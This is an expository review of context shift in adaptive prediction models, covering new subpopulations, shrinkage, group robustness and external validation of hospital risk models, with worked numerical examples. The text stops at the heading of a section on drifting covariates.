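# Context shift at test time: new subpopulations, drifting covariates and unseen measurement policies

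## What context is and how it can shift

A predictive model uses known facts about a case, such as a patient's pulse and age, to estimate something unknown, such as the chance that the patient will soon need intensive care. Developers fit the model to past cases (the training data) and then use it on new ones (deployment). Many models also adjust to the situation before they predict, using information such as the hospital, the season, the kind of patient, or a handful of examples that the user supplies. This information is the model's context, and a model that uses it is an adaptive model. Context shift is a difference between the distribution of contexts in training and in deployment. It happens when a hospital opens a maternity ward, when its patients grow older, or when its doctors stop ordering a blood test.

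Adaptation helps because the same measurement can mean different things in different settings. But an adaptive model learns how to adapt from the contexts in its training data, so a shift in context can make the part of the model that handles such differences less reliable.

### Adaptive models and pooled models

Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, a review that covers both statistics and machine learning, write the general form of such a model as

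$$\hat{y} = f(x;\theta(c))$$

Here $x$ is the input, $c$ is the context, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into a prediction. In an adaptive model, $\theta$ depends on the context. A pooled model uses the same $\theta$ for every case. It is the natural baseline because an adaptive model that can't beat it gains nothing from adapting and may predict worse.

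For an explicit example, take a model that scores each patient's risk of deterioration, with coefficients that depend on the ward:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0(c) + \beta_1(c)\cdot\text{pulse} + \beta_2(c)\cdot\text{age}$$

Statisticians call this a varying-coefficient model. On a surgical ward a racing pulse is a bad sign, so $\beta_1$ might be 0.04 per beat (all numbers here are invented). On a maternity ward labour alone can raise the pulse, so $\beta_1$ might be 0.01. Forty extra beats per minute then add 1.6 points in surgery and 0.4 in maternity. A pooled model must use a single value, say 0.03, and adds 1.2 points on both wards, which is too little for the surgical patient and three times the right amount for the woman in labour.

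How the model gets its coefficients matters a good deal when contexts shift. The simplest method fits each ward separately, so a ward with no past patients has no coefficients. Kernel methods fit the coefficients afresh for each query, and give past cases more weight the closer their context is to the present one. A third method uses a neural network that takes a description of the context as input and outputs the coefficients. Yao and colleagues point out that this method needs no data from the new context. That is convenient but a little dangerous, because the network will output coefficients even for a ward unlike everything in its training data, and nothing in the output marks them as a guess.

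An in-context learner is a large pretrained model, either a language model or a similar model for tabular data (a tabular foundation model), that adapts to labelled examples supplied with the query. For example, a user might give it twenty past patients from a ward with their outcomes, followed by the new patient. The examples change the model's computation but not its weights, and the adaptation involves no visible coefficients. If pulse did not predict trouble among those twenty patients, a good in-context learner will mostly ignore the new patient's pulse. The prompt need not name the ward, because the examples provide that information.

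These look like very different machines, but Yao and colleagues prove that they coincide in a simple case. With squared error, linear prediction and fixed features, both amount to kernel ridge regression, a standard method that predicts from similarity to past cases. Either way the prediction is a weighted sum of known outcomes,

$$\hat{f}(x^*,c^*)=\sum_{i}\alpha_i(c^*)\,y_i$$

In the varying-coefficient model, the weights $\alpha_i$ come from a similarity function chosen by the statistician, while in the in-context learner they come from attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of a transformer network's input counts. The proof covers only a single linear attention layer, which is much simpler than a full language model. Still, it gives some reason to expect that both methods will have to rely on poor matches when no past case resembles the present one.

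Falling back on a pooled model is not automatically safe. *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car when the car in the next lane brakes. Near a pedestrian crossing, the braking is evidence of a pedestrian whom the self-driving car's sensors may have missed, but elsewhere the other car may just be turning left. Always copying the other car leads to needless braking and risks a rear-end collision, while always ignoring it risks hitting someone. Pooled models can also fit the largest group and neglect the rest, or settle on an average that describes nobody. In the worst case, the trend in the pooled data is the opposite of the trend within every group (Simpson's paradox).

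### Which features count as context

People use the word "context" loosely. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Peter Turney tried to define it more precisely in *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features*, which sorts the features of a case into primary, contextual and irrelevant ones. A primary feature helps predict the outcome on its own, while a contextual feature helps only in combination with others. For a program that recognises spoken vowels, the sound spectrum is primary, the speaker's accent is contextual, and the speaker's hair colour is irrelevant.

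Turney gives a small numerical example of the effect. An outcome $Y$ equals 1 with probability 0.5. When the primary feature is 1, that probability drops to 0.44, so the best guess is 0. The contextual feature alone leaves the probability at 0.5. But when both features are 1, the probability is 0.53, so the best guess becomes 1.

This definition is stricter than the one Yao and colleagues use, and it is too strict for hospitals. The ward affects what a pulse means, but it also predicts risk directly, since patients in intensive care are sicker than patients in maternity. In the broader sense, something is context if it sets the model's parameters.

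Turney also ran an early test under a deliberate context shift. In 1993 Turney, in *Exploiting Context When Learning to Classify*, worked with 242 observations of an aircraft gas turbine that was either healthy or had one of seven implanted faults. Roughly half of the observations came from warmer weather and half from cooler weather. Turney trained on one half, tested on the other, and then swapped them. The adaptive step rescaled each engine reading $x_i$ by what one would expect in that weather:

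$$v_i = \frac{x_i-\mu_i(c)}{\sigma_i(c)}$$

where $\mu_i(c)$ and $\sigma_i(c)$ are the expected value and spread of the reading for a healthy engine under conditions $c$. A classifier that compares new cases with stored ones got 42% right on average without this step and 55% with it. Linear regression gained 7 points.

That is a real gain across a shift, but the healthy observations used to learn $\mu$ and $\sigma$ spanned a range of weather conditions. The adaptive step had therefore already learned from weather that was new to the fault classifier. The experiment supports adaptation when the adaptive step has data from the new contexts to learn from, but it doesn't show what happens without such data.

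### Three ways a shift can hurt

One overall error rate is a poor guide here, because it blends contexts where the model does well with contexts where it does badly. Yao and colleagues therefore start from the context-conditional risk,

$$R(f\mid c)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(x,c),y)\mid c\right]$$

which is the expected loss among cases in context $c$. The loss $\ell$ scores how wrong a prediction is. If it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $R(f\mid c)$ is just the error rate in that context. The total risk is the average over contexts, each weighted by how often it occurs:

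$$R(f)=\sum_{c}p(c)\,R(f\mid c)$$

Suppose that group A makes up 90% of the training cases and the model errs on 5% of them, while group B makes up 10% and the model errs on 20%. Total error is $0.9\times5\%+0.1\times20\%=6.5\%$. If we deploy the same model somewhere with equal numbers of A and B, total error almost doubles to $0.5\times5\%+0.5\times20\%=12.5\%$, even though the model's error rate on each group hasn't changed.

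Now suppose a group C, absent from training, makes up a tenth of all cases, with A and B sharing the rest equally. If the model errs on 40% of C, total error is 15.25%. But the 40% is a guess. The training data contain no cases from C, so the error rate on C could be anything from 0% to 100%, which puts total error anywhere between 11.25% and 21.25%.

A third kind of shift can occur when the measurement policy changes, even if the groups and their mix stay the same. Suppose that B consists of the patients whom staff mark "for observation", and that after a reorganisation staff start to use the mark for sicker patients. The model's error on B then rises from 20% to 35%, although the records look the same.

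| Situation | Share of A, B, C | Error on A, B, C | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 90%, 10%, none | 5%, 20%, unknown | 6.5% |
| Equal mix | 50%, 50%, none | 5%, 20%, unknown | 12.5% |
| Group C arrives | 45%, 45%, 10% | 5%, 20%, 40% | 15.25% |
| B changes meaning | 90%, 10%, none | 5%, 35%, unknown | 8.0% |
| B changes meaning and shrinks | 95%, 5%, none | 5%, 35%, unknown | 6.5% |

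The last row is the most troubling because total error is the same as in training, even though the model has become much worse for everyone in B. Practitioners seem to know this problem from experience. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, a 2025 study of current practice, reports that teams in four of seven sessions defined customer segments and tracked metrics separately for each.

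A little algebra separates the three effects in general. Write $p(c)$ and $R_P$ for the frequencies and risks in training, $q(c)$ and $R_Q$ for those in deployment, and $S$ for the training support, the set of contexts that occur in training at all. Then

$$R_Q(f)-R_P(f)=\underbrace{\sum_{c\in S}\left(q(c)-p(c)\right)R_P(f\mid c)}_{\text{changed frequency}}+\underbrace{\sum_{c\in S}q(c)\left(R_Q(f\mid c)-R_P(f\mid c)\right)}_{\text{changed meaning}}+\underbrace{\sum_{c\notin S}q(c)\,R_Q(f\mid c)}_{\text{outside the support}}$$

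A developer can calculate the part of the change in error due to changed context frequencies without new outcome labels, using the old error rates and a count of how often each context occurs in deployment. The other two parts require labelled cases from deployment. A shift in the mix of contexts is therefore the easiest of the three to manage, even when it affects total error the most.

A change in the mix of A and B can still overturn the case for adapting. Suppose a pooled model has an error rate of 8% on A and 14% on B, and so does better on B than the adaptive model. This can easily happen when B is small and the adaptive model has fitted its B parameters to noise. The adaptive model has the lower overall error on the training mix, 6.5% against 8.6%, but the higher error on an equal mix, 12.5% against 11%. The two models have equal error when B makes up a third of cases, so a developer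 who chose the adaptive model on its training-mix score has the better model only if B's share stays below that.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) develops a practical version of this accounting. Its running example is a model that predicts employment, trained on people in West Virginia and used in Maryland, where its accuracy falls from 70% to 61%. The method splits such a drop into three parts, caused by more of the harder cases that were already common in training, a changed relation between features and outcome, and cases that were rare or unseen in training. For harder but familiar cases, reweighting the West Virginia data may be enough. A changed relation may require new labels from Maryland or additional features, while rare and unseen cases call for a survey of the missing groups. The method works with any variable in place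 of the features, so one can apply it directly to context.

The border between "more frequent" and "outside the support" is less sharp than the algebra suggests, because a context with two training cases is hardly better than one with none. Cai and colleagues use a shared distribution, proportional to $pq/(p+q)$, that gives most weight to values common in both places. Applied to the row where group C arrives, their method attributes 1.7 points of the increase to harder familiar cases and 7.0 to rare or unseen ones, while the sum above gives 4.75 and 4.0. Both divide the same 8.75-point increase, and the split depends on whether B, at a tenth of the training data, counts as familiar. Cai and colleagues warn that this division can be somewhat arbitrary. The part due to a changed relation is more reliable.

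### Covariate, label and concept shift

Most of the literature on changing data sorts shifts differently, by what happens to the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and outcomes $Y$. One can factor that distribution in two ways:

$$P(X,Y)=P(Y\mid X)\,P(X)=P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) gives the usual definitions. In covariate shift, the inputs $P(X)$ change while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. In label shift, $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same, as when an epidemic makes a disease more common but its symptoms don't change. In concept shift, or concept drift, $P(Y\mid X)$ changes. Pure cases are rare. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism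 that neither covariate shift nor label shift alone covers common tasks, and analyses a kind of shift that combines the two.

If we treat the context as part of the input, we can connect this scheme with the three ways a shift can hurt. A change in the frequency of known contexts is then a covariate shift, and the standard remedy is importance weighting, which refits the model with each training case weighted by $q(c)/p(c)$. In the equal-mix example, a case from A gets weight 0.56 and a case from B gets weight 5. Contexts outside the support are formally a covariate shift too, but the weight for group C would be $0.1/0$, and reweighting cannot supply cases that nobody collected. Changed meaning is a concept shift if the same inputs in the same context now lead to different outcomes. It may also be a covariate shift within the context, if the people the context label covers have changed.

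Label shift can fall into more than one of these categories. If a symptom is nine times as common among the sick as among the healthy, and 10% of patients are sick, a patient with the symptom has a 50% chance of being sick. If the share of sick patients rises to 30%, that chance rises to 79%. The epidemic fills some wards more than others, which changes how often each context occurs, and it also changes how likely a patient with a given record is to be sick within each ward.

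How a shift is classified depends on the model's inputs. Suppose that 30% of intensive-care patients with a fast pulse deteriorate, compared with 5% of maternity patients with a fast pulse. If a fifth of the fast-pulse patients are in intensive care and the rest are in maternity, 10% deteriorate overall. If the intensive-care share rises to four fifths, 25% do. A pooled model that doesn't take the ward as an input faces a concept shift, because the relation between pulse and outcome has changed. For an adaptive model that uses the ward as context, only the mix of patients has changed. The best argument for adapting is that recording the context can turn a hard shift into an easy one.

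Widmer and Kubat already used the term "context shifts" in this sense in 1994, in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*. A change in some unrecorded circumstance alters the rule that a program is learning. They note, for example, that mild weather means something different in Siberia than in Central Africa.

Terminology varies between papers. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) uses "concept drift" for any unforeseeable change over time in the joint distribution, which would include covariate shift. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) uses "context drift" as the general term and treats concept drift as one type. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, uses "context shift" more broadly than this report does, for any meaningful change in how data are generated,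 whether or not a model adapts to it. This includes changes in who is in the data and when and where the data were collected, as well as deliberate tampering.

Groh criticises the standard taxonomy for describing the symptoms of a shift, such as a difference in $P(X)$ between two datasets, but not its causes. The criticism is fair, and it applies equally to the three sums above, which locate the extra error without explaining it. A developer who wants to foresee a shift needs to think about causes, such as new patients, an ageing population or a changed laboratory contract.

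### The forms that context shift takes

Yao and colleagues give new subpopulations, drifting covariates and unseen measurement policies as examples of context shift.

A new subpopulation is a group of cases that was absent or nearly absent from the training data. Group C is a clear example, and harm usually comes from contexts outside the support of the training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, describe the training data as a mixture of groups, $\sum_g \alpha_g P_g$, and the deployment data as the same groups in different proportions, $\sum_g \beta_g P_g$. A shift from A-heavy data to an equal mix fits this description. A group with $\alpha_g=0$ and $\beta_g>0$ is new, so the model has to rely on whatever carries over from the groups it was trained on.

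Drifting covariates are measured quantities whose distribution changes, often gradually, such as patients' ages, the outside temperature, or the brightness of images from an ageing scanner. At first the drift mostly changes how frequent familiar values are. If it continues long enough, cases start to fall outside the range of the training data. In in-context learning, a version of this can happen within a single prompt, when the query comes from a different range than the context examples.

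A measurement policy is the rule or habit that decides what gets measured, when and how. Suppose that doctors order a certain blood test only when they suspect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The mere presence of a result is then a warning sign, and a model can learn to treat it as one. If the hospital adds the test to its routine admission panel, the presence of a result no longer signals anything, although the patients and their blood are just as before. That is changed meaning. If the hospital drops the test altogether, the model may face a combination of present and missing values that never occurred in training, which is a context outside the support. (Yao and colleagues count the pattern of missing measurements as a context in its own right.)

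The forms overlap because a single event usually changes several things at once. Six of the twelve standard research datasets that Yang and colleagues examined combine two or more types of subpopulation shift. When a city hospital takes over a rural clinic, for example, its risk model is applied to farm workers for the first time, to an older range of patients, and to results from a laboratory that runs different tests. Total error may rise by a few points, but the hospital cannot tell from that figure alone whether to reweight its old data, collect outcomes for the farm workers, or find out how the clinic's doctors decide to order a blood test.

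## New subpopulations: predicting for groups the model has not seen

When a city hospital takes over a rural clinic, the new patients can differ from the old ones in several ways. Suppose the hospital's risk model uses each patient's age band and occupation as context. Retired people were in the training data but now make up more of the cases. Farm workers were not in the data, but they can be identified by their recorded occupation. There may also be patients with long exposure to pesticides, who were not in the data either. Nobody records that exposure, so these patients can't be identified from their records.

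For the retired patients, an adaptive model uses the parameters it has fitted to retired people. If the new retired patients resemble those in the training data, the error rate within the group stays the same and only the overall error rate changes. This works less well for a group that was small in training, because its parameters were fitted to few cases.

In-context learners also have this weakness, and it can be seen in their attention weights. TabPFN, a widely used tabular foundation model, predicts by distributing attention across the labelled context examples and adding up the attention on each outcome. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) simulated context examples in which two large groups made up 90% of cases and two small groups made up the other 10%, then tested on equal numbers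 from all four. Accuracy averaged over the groups was about 66%, but only about 31% on the worst group. For a typical case from a large group, 97% of the attention went to examples from the same group. For a typical case from a small group, the figure was 23%, so the prediction came mostly from the outcomes of other groups.

Depending on how it was built, an explicit model has no coefficients for the farm workers, uses those from the nearest past contexts, or uses guessed ones. An in-context learner predicts from examples of other groups unless someone adds farm workers to the prompt. Any of these approaches may work badly, but the developer can anticipate the problem because a simple check of whether an occupation occurs in the training data will flag all of these patients.

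The patients exposed to pesticides get no such flag. The model treats them as ordinary retired people or office workers, and attaches the narrow uncertainty that comes from thousands of past cases. The count of each context looks normal. Unless these patients' other measurements are odd, only their outcomes can reveal the problem, and the outcomes arrive after the predictions. (Detectors of unusual inputs, which *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) compares on datasets including Camelyon17 and Waterbirds, need something unusual to detect.)

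*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests a case close to this one by changing the make-up of the smallest group in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, while keeping the group's definition the same. One method did slightly better than its rivals on the original data, but its worst-group accuracy dropped by about 34.7% after the change.

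The model's own uncertainty is also an unreliable way to find hidden contexts. In their driving and image experiments, Ghosal and colleagues tried methods that collect more data where the model is least certain, and these methods failed when the contexts were hidden. Having people mark which features matter in a small fraction of the training cases did help, improving results by around 5% on real driving data and 15% in simulated control tasks. But the annotators have to know about the context already, and the method does not try to handle contexts absent from training.

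### Borrowing from other groups

A handful of farm workers is too few to fit a model on, and the average over all groups may be wrong for them. A hierarchical model combines their data with that average. It treats the groups as draws from a population of groups, so the groups in the training data indicate what to expect from a new one.

Let $\theta_j$ be the number of extra days that patients in group $j$ stay in hospital, compared with the typical group. The simplest version assumes

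$$\theta_j\sim N(0,\tau^2),\qquad y_{ij}\sim N(\theta_j,\sigma^2)$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the extra stay of patient $i$ in group $j$, $\tau^2$ is the variance between groups and $\sigma^2$ is the variance among patients within a group (the noise). The average stay $\bar y_j$ of $n$ patients from the group has variance $\sigma^2/n$ around the group's true effect. The population average, which is 0, has variance $\tau^2$ around it. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives

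$$\hat\theta_j=w_n\,\bar y_j+(1-w_n)\cdot 0,\qquad w_n=\frac{n/\sigma^2}{n/\sigma^2+1/\tau^2}=\frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

If the between-group variance is 4 and the noise variance is 16 (invented numbers), groups typically differ by about 2 days and patients within a group by about 4. With $n$ patients from the group, the group's own data get weight $4n/(4n+16)$, which is 0 for no patients, 0.5 for 4 and 0.8 for 16. Statisticians call the pull towards the population average "shrinkage".

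Shrinkage works well on ordinary groups. With four patients, the group's own average and the population average each have an expected squared error of 4, and combining them reduces it to 2.

The problem arises when a group lies far outside the assumed population. Suppose farm workers stay 10 days longer than the typical group. That is five between-group standard deviations from the average. The model assigns a probability of less than one in a million to a group that far out.

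| Patients from the group | Weight on their own data | Expected estimate (truth is 10) | Stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.9 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 9.4 | 0.5 |

With four patients, the expected estimate is 5 days and the stated standard deviation is about 1.4, giving a usual 95% interval of about 2.2 to 7.8 days. Over repeated samples of four patients, such intervals would contain the true value only about 1% of the time. Borrowing halves the expected squared error on ordinary groups, but on this one it raises the error to 26, more than six times the 4 expected from the plain average of the four patients.

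The model is overconfident because its stated variance, $\tau^2\sigma^2/(n\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, depends on the number of patients but not on their outcomes. The stated uncertainty is the same whether four patients average 10 extra days or none. A developer can catch this by comparing the group's average with the range the model predicted, since an average of 10 from four patients is 3.5 standard deviations from the predicted mean. The developer can also assume a heavier-tailed distribution of group effects, which makes the model borrow less from other groups when a group looks very unusual. Both remedies need outcomes from the new group.

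They also need someone to know that the group is new. If the farm workers are recorded under an old group with 400 past patients and a true effect of zero, the model predicts about zero extra days with a stated standard deviation of 0.2, and the prediction is wrong by 10 days.

### How much similar data a model can draw on

Many contexts, such as age or income, are points on a scale and not separate groups. A model can then learn from past cases with similar contexts, and the question is how far away it should look. Yao and colleagues answer with an effective sample size,

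$$N_{\text{eff}}(c,\delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{d(c_i,c)}{\delta}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two contexts, $\delta$ sets how far the model looks, and the kernel $K$ falls from 1 for an identical context towards 0 for a distant one. It is a count of past cases in which close ones count fully and distant ones count little or not at all. For each parameter in context $c$, the expected squared error then satisfies

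$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\hat\theta_j(c)-\theta_j(c)\|^2\right]\lesssim\frac{\sigma^2}{N_{\text{eff}}(c,\delta)}+\delta^{2\alpha}+\lambda^2$$

up to constant factors. The first term is the variance due to noise, which falls as the model takes in more cases. The term $\delta^{2\alpha}$ is the bias from using cases that are not quite like the present one, where $\alpha$ describes how smoothly the true parameters change with context. The last term is the bias from any extra smoothing, of strength $\lambda$.

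For example, suppose 1,000 past cases are spread evenly over a context scale from 0 to 1, with a noise variance of 16. Suppose also that $\alpha$ and the constants are 1, there is no extra smoothing, and every case within $\delta$ counts fully. In the middle of the scale, the bound is lowest when $\delta$ is about 0.16, which takes in some 320 cases and gives a bound of 0.08. A new group at 1.5 has no cases within 0.5 of it, so $\delta$ must exceed 0.5, and the lowest possible bound is about 0.52, roughly seven times as large.

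This calculation is rather optimistic, because it assumes that the parameters keep changing gradually beyond the edge of the data. A developer can work out the effective sample size from the contexts alone, but can't use the training data to check that assumption. The bound is misleading for a hidden group, because the recorded context matches hundreds of old cases exactly, which makes the effective sample size large and the noise term small.

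### More groups or more data per group

A developer with a fixed budget can collect many cases from a few groups or a few cases from many groups. Yao and colleagues cite a finding that the second option can be better. The finding comes from *Learning to estimate sample-specific transcriptional networks for 7,000 tumors* (Ellington, Lengerich and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with their review.

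Ellington and colleagues simulated two variables whose correlation equals the context, a number between −1 and 1. A pooled model averaged these correlations to about zero, which was wrong for almost every context. Models fitted separately to each context improved only with more samples per context. The researchers also trained a neural network to set the parameters for each context. Its estimates improved as the number of contexts grew, and with enough contexts it was accurate even when each had very few samples. With too few contexts, it could do worse than either the separate models or the pooled one.

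They then applied the method to 7,997 tumours of 25 cancer types, using patient details, immune-cell measurements and mutations as context to predict patterns of gene activity. Some types are rare. One kidney cancer had 75 training patients, and a separate model for it would have had 2,500 parameters. In the test most relevant to new groups, they left out each cancer type in turn and predicted for it with a model trained on the other 24. Adapting to context reduced the error on 22 of the 25 types.

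That is good evidence that an adaptive model can handle a group it has never seen, but the number of groups only partly explains this. In the hospital-stay example, a model that has seen a million groups and knows the population average exactly still has an expected squared error of 4 on a new group with no data, because the groups differ. It can do better only if the context predicts how they differ, as a tumour's mutations partly predict its gene activity. Training on many groups lets the model learn that relationship, but not if the context is just a hospital's name.

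### How much accuracy models lose

The largest body of evidence on performance in unseen groups comes from hospitals. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive care (*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*). Only 84 had tested a model at a hospital that contributed no training data, and 82 of those reported an AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who deteriorates above a random patient who doesn't (0.5 is chance).

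The AUROC changed by an average of −0.037 at the new hospitals, with a 95% interval from −0.052 to −0.027. A model that scores 0.85 where it was developed would, on average, score about 0.81 at a new hospital. Individual changes varied widely, from −0.391 to +0.140. The AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%.

These figures come from a narrow set of hospitals, since 83% of the validated studies used one or both of two public American datasets. The AUROC also depends on the mix of patients, because a mixture of very sick and fairly healthy people is easier to rank than a ward where everyone is similar. A model's AUROC can therefore rise at a new hospital even though the model is no better, and some of the losses may come from hospitals that measure different things. The review didn't separate adaptive models from others, so its figures show the size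 of the problem but not how much adapting helps.

Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested in-context learners more directly. They ran nine tabular foundation models on three datasets from TableShift, a benchmark that holds back part of the population for testing. The models received the training data as context examples and predicted outcomes for the held-back cases. One task was to predict raised lead levels in children's blood, with the data split by household poverty. Another was to predict whether Americans vote, with the southern states held back. The third, on loan repayment, changed the proportion of people who repay, so it doesn't really test prediction for new groups.

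AUROC dropped least for the southern voters (by 0.003) and most for the poverty split (by 0.060). Models that did better on familiar cases generally did better on the held-out ones too.

The details are less reliable. Loza and colleagues write that every model lost accuracy on every dataset, but their chart shows some small gains. They also class TabPFN as pretrained on real data, while Kim and colleagues describe its pretraining data as synthetic, so the comparison of pretraining methods deserves little weight. The study tested only foundation models and gave them no examples from the new population, so it can't show whether in-context learning copes better than older methods or how much a few local examples would help.

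### Training for the worst group

One response to unequal performance is to train for the worst case. In 2020 Sagawa and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. It solves

$$\min_f\max_{\lambda}\sum_g\lambda_g L_g(f)$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$ and $\lambda$ is any mix of the groups. The worst possible mix always consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so the method minimises the loss of the worst group.

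The adaptive model from earlier errs on 5% of group A and 20% of group B, while the pooled model errs on 8% and 14%. On a training mix that is 90% A, ordinary training selects the adaptive model. Group DRO selects the pooled model because its higher group error is 14%, compared with 20% for the adaptive model. The pooled model's total error then can't exceed 14% on any mix of A and B in deployment, provided that its error within each group stays the same. This guarantee doesn't cover group C, because C is not a mix of A and B.

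Much of the benchmark work from that period has the same limit. In the training data for Waterbirds, a classic test, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The test data contain the same four combinations of bird and background in different proportions. The later WILDS collection, however, separated such changes in proportion from shifts to entirely new places.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, show that training on equal numbers from each group, long the standard advice, is often unnecessary. In a mathematical model with four groups, they calculated the accuracy for 117,649 training mixes, always testing on equal numbers from each group. The balanced mix scored 0.921, and the best tenth of all mixes, including some that were far from balanced, scored at least 0.918. A hospital that can't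 find enough farm workers for a balanced dataset might therefore do nearly as well with an unbalanced one. The paper also derives which group to collect more of next.

Kim and colleagues apply group DRO to in-context learners. Their method sorts the training cases into estimated groups, then adjusts only the part of TabPFN that scales attention (0.016% of its parameters) to reduce the loss in the worst group. In their simulation, the share of a typical small-group case's attention that went to its own group rose from 23% to 56%. Across five real datasets, average accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.9% to 72.6%.

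Those are large gains, but on income data from Massachusetts, where TabPFN already got 77.0% right in the worst group, the adjustment lowered that to 70.9%. These tests also use groups, such as women with high incomes, that combine a personal attribute with the outcome. Nobody can know a new person's group before knowing their outcome, so a model could not adapt directly to these groups as contexts.

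Other papers apply the same objective to different kinds of groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups problems by difficulty when training language models to reason. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses data sources as groups, and its method has to handle the worst source changing as the model learns. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), a group consists of patients for whom doctors ordered the same tests. The groups that these methods protect all appear in the training data.

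### Adapting to a new group or falling back on the pooled model

Researchers disagree about whether a hospital should train a model on its own patients or use one trained on patients from many hospitals. *Exploring the limits of localization* (Cao, Balczewski and colleagues, 2026) makes a strong case for pooling. The study used data from 43,926 heart operations at 23 American hospitals to predict kidney injury after surgery, and compared a model trained on all the data with models trained at each hospital. The local model was not the best at any of the 23 hospitals. On later patients, the pooled model had an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.770 for the local models. At four hospitals outside the training data, which had no local models, the pooled model reached 0.882. About half of the benefit of pooling came from the first four hospitals.

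Savalli, Wichmann and colleagues (2024), in *Multicenter comparative analysis of local and aggregated data training strategies*, found nearly the opposite. They predicted outcomes for 6,046 COVID-19 patients at 14 Brazilian hospitals and compared local training with seven ways of combining data. Local training predicted admission to intensive care best at 11 hospitals and mechanical ventilation best at 10.

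Advocates of pooling can reply that the Brazilian samples were small. One hospital had 56 patients, leaving about 17 for testing, and the study picked the best strategy on those same test patients. Three of the four smallest hospitals did better with combined data, as we would expect from the shrinkage formula. Still, local training was one of eight options, and noise alone is unlikely to explain why it won so often.

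Advocates of local models can reply that the hospitals Cao and colleagues studied were similar. All of them perform heart surgery, and academic hospitals supplied 98% of the cases. In Brazil, by contrast, the share of patients admitted to intensive care ranged from 22% in the Northeast to 95% in the Midwest. The AUROC also measures only how well a model ranks patients, so a model that overstates everyone's risk by half gets the same score as a correct one. Cao and colleagues did not check whether predicted risks matched observed risks at each hospital, and they accept that pooled models may need local recalibration.

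Some of the evidence for local models compares them with a model from one other hospital, when they should be compared with a model trained on pooled data from several. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (Sun, Depraetere and colleagues, 2022) tested models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury in live use at three German hospitals. The average AUROC at discharge was 0.942 with a hospital's own model and 0.863 with a model from one of the other hospitals. In *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival*, a model's AUROC fell from 0.835 at the hospital that trained it to 0.633 at another, though transfer in the reverse direction showed the opposite pattern. These results are good reasons not to borrow a model from a single hospital, but they don't show that a local model is better than a pooled one, which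 is trained on more varied data.

*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* compared pooled and single-hospital models in the Netherlands. A model trained on pooled data from two hospitals did as well at each of them as that hospital's own model. At a third hospital, the pooled model scored 5.4 points (of 100) below the model trained there, while the models from the first two hospitals scored 6.0 and 6.8 points below it. So the pooled model was the best choice for a hospital with no data of its own, but a local model was better once there were enough data to train one.

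The choice between reusing a model and training one locally also seems to depend on the outcome being predicted. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* recommends reusing and adapting a model of death in intensive care, but training a model of discharge locally. On three outside databases, discharge models trained from scratch had AUROCs of 0.823, 0.716 and 0.759, compared with 0.815, 0.698 and 0.734 for models that started from the original one. This makes sense because the date of discharge depends on free beds and hospital policy as well as on the patient's condition. The Brazilian results show a similar pattern. Local training did better at 11 of 14 hospitals for intensive-care admission, which is partly a policy decision, and at 9 of 14 for death, although with so few hospitals that difference could easily be chance.

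In-context learners are easy to adapt to a hospital, which only has to supply its own past patients as examples. In *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, TabPFN used in this way had the highest or tied-highest AUROC of five methods at four of five hospitals, and the lowest at the fifth.

In the hierarchical model, a hospital can give a group's own data any weight from 0, which is the pooled answer, to 1, which is the local answer. For ordinary groups, the best weight lies in between. But for the farm workers with a true effect of 10 days, the local estimate from even a single patient has an expected squared error of 16, compared with 100 for the pooled average and about 65 for the shrunken estimate from that patient.

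Nobody knows in advance which sort of group has arrived, so the choice has to rest on measurements for that group. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) subtracts the personalised model's error on the group from the generic model's error. A negative value means adapting harms the group. Yao and colleagues propose the same difference as a function of the number of labelled cases from the context, which would show a hospital how many farm workers' outcomes it needs before adaptation helps. An overall score can't replace these group measurements. *When Personalization Harms* (2022) gives a constructed example where personalising a model by age and sex cuts total errors from 50 to 24 but leaves one group worse off.

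## Drifting covariates: when learning from examples goes wrong

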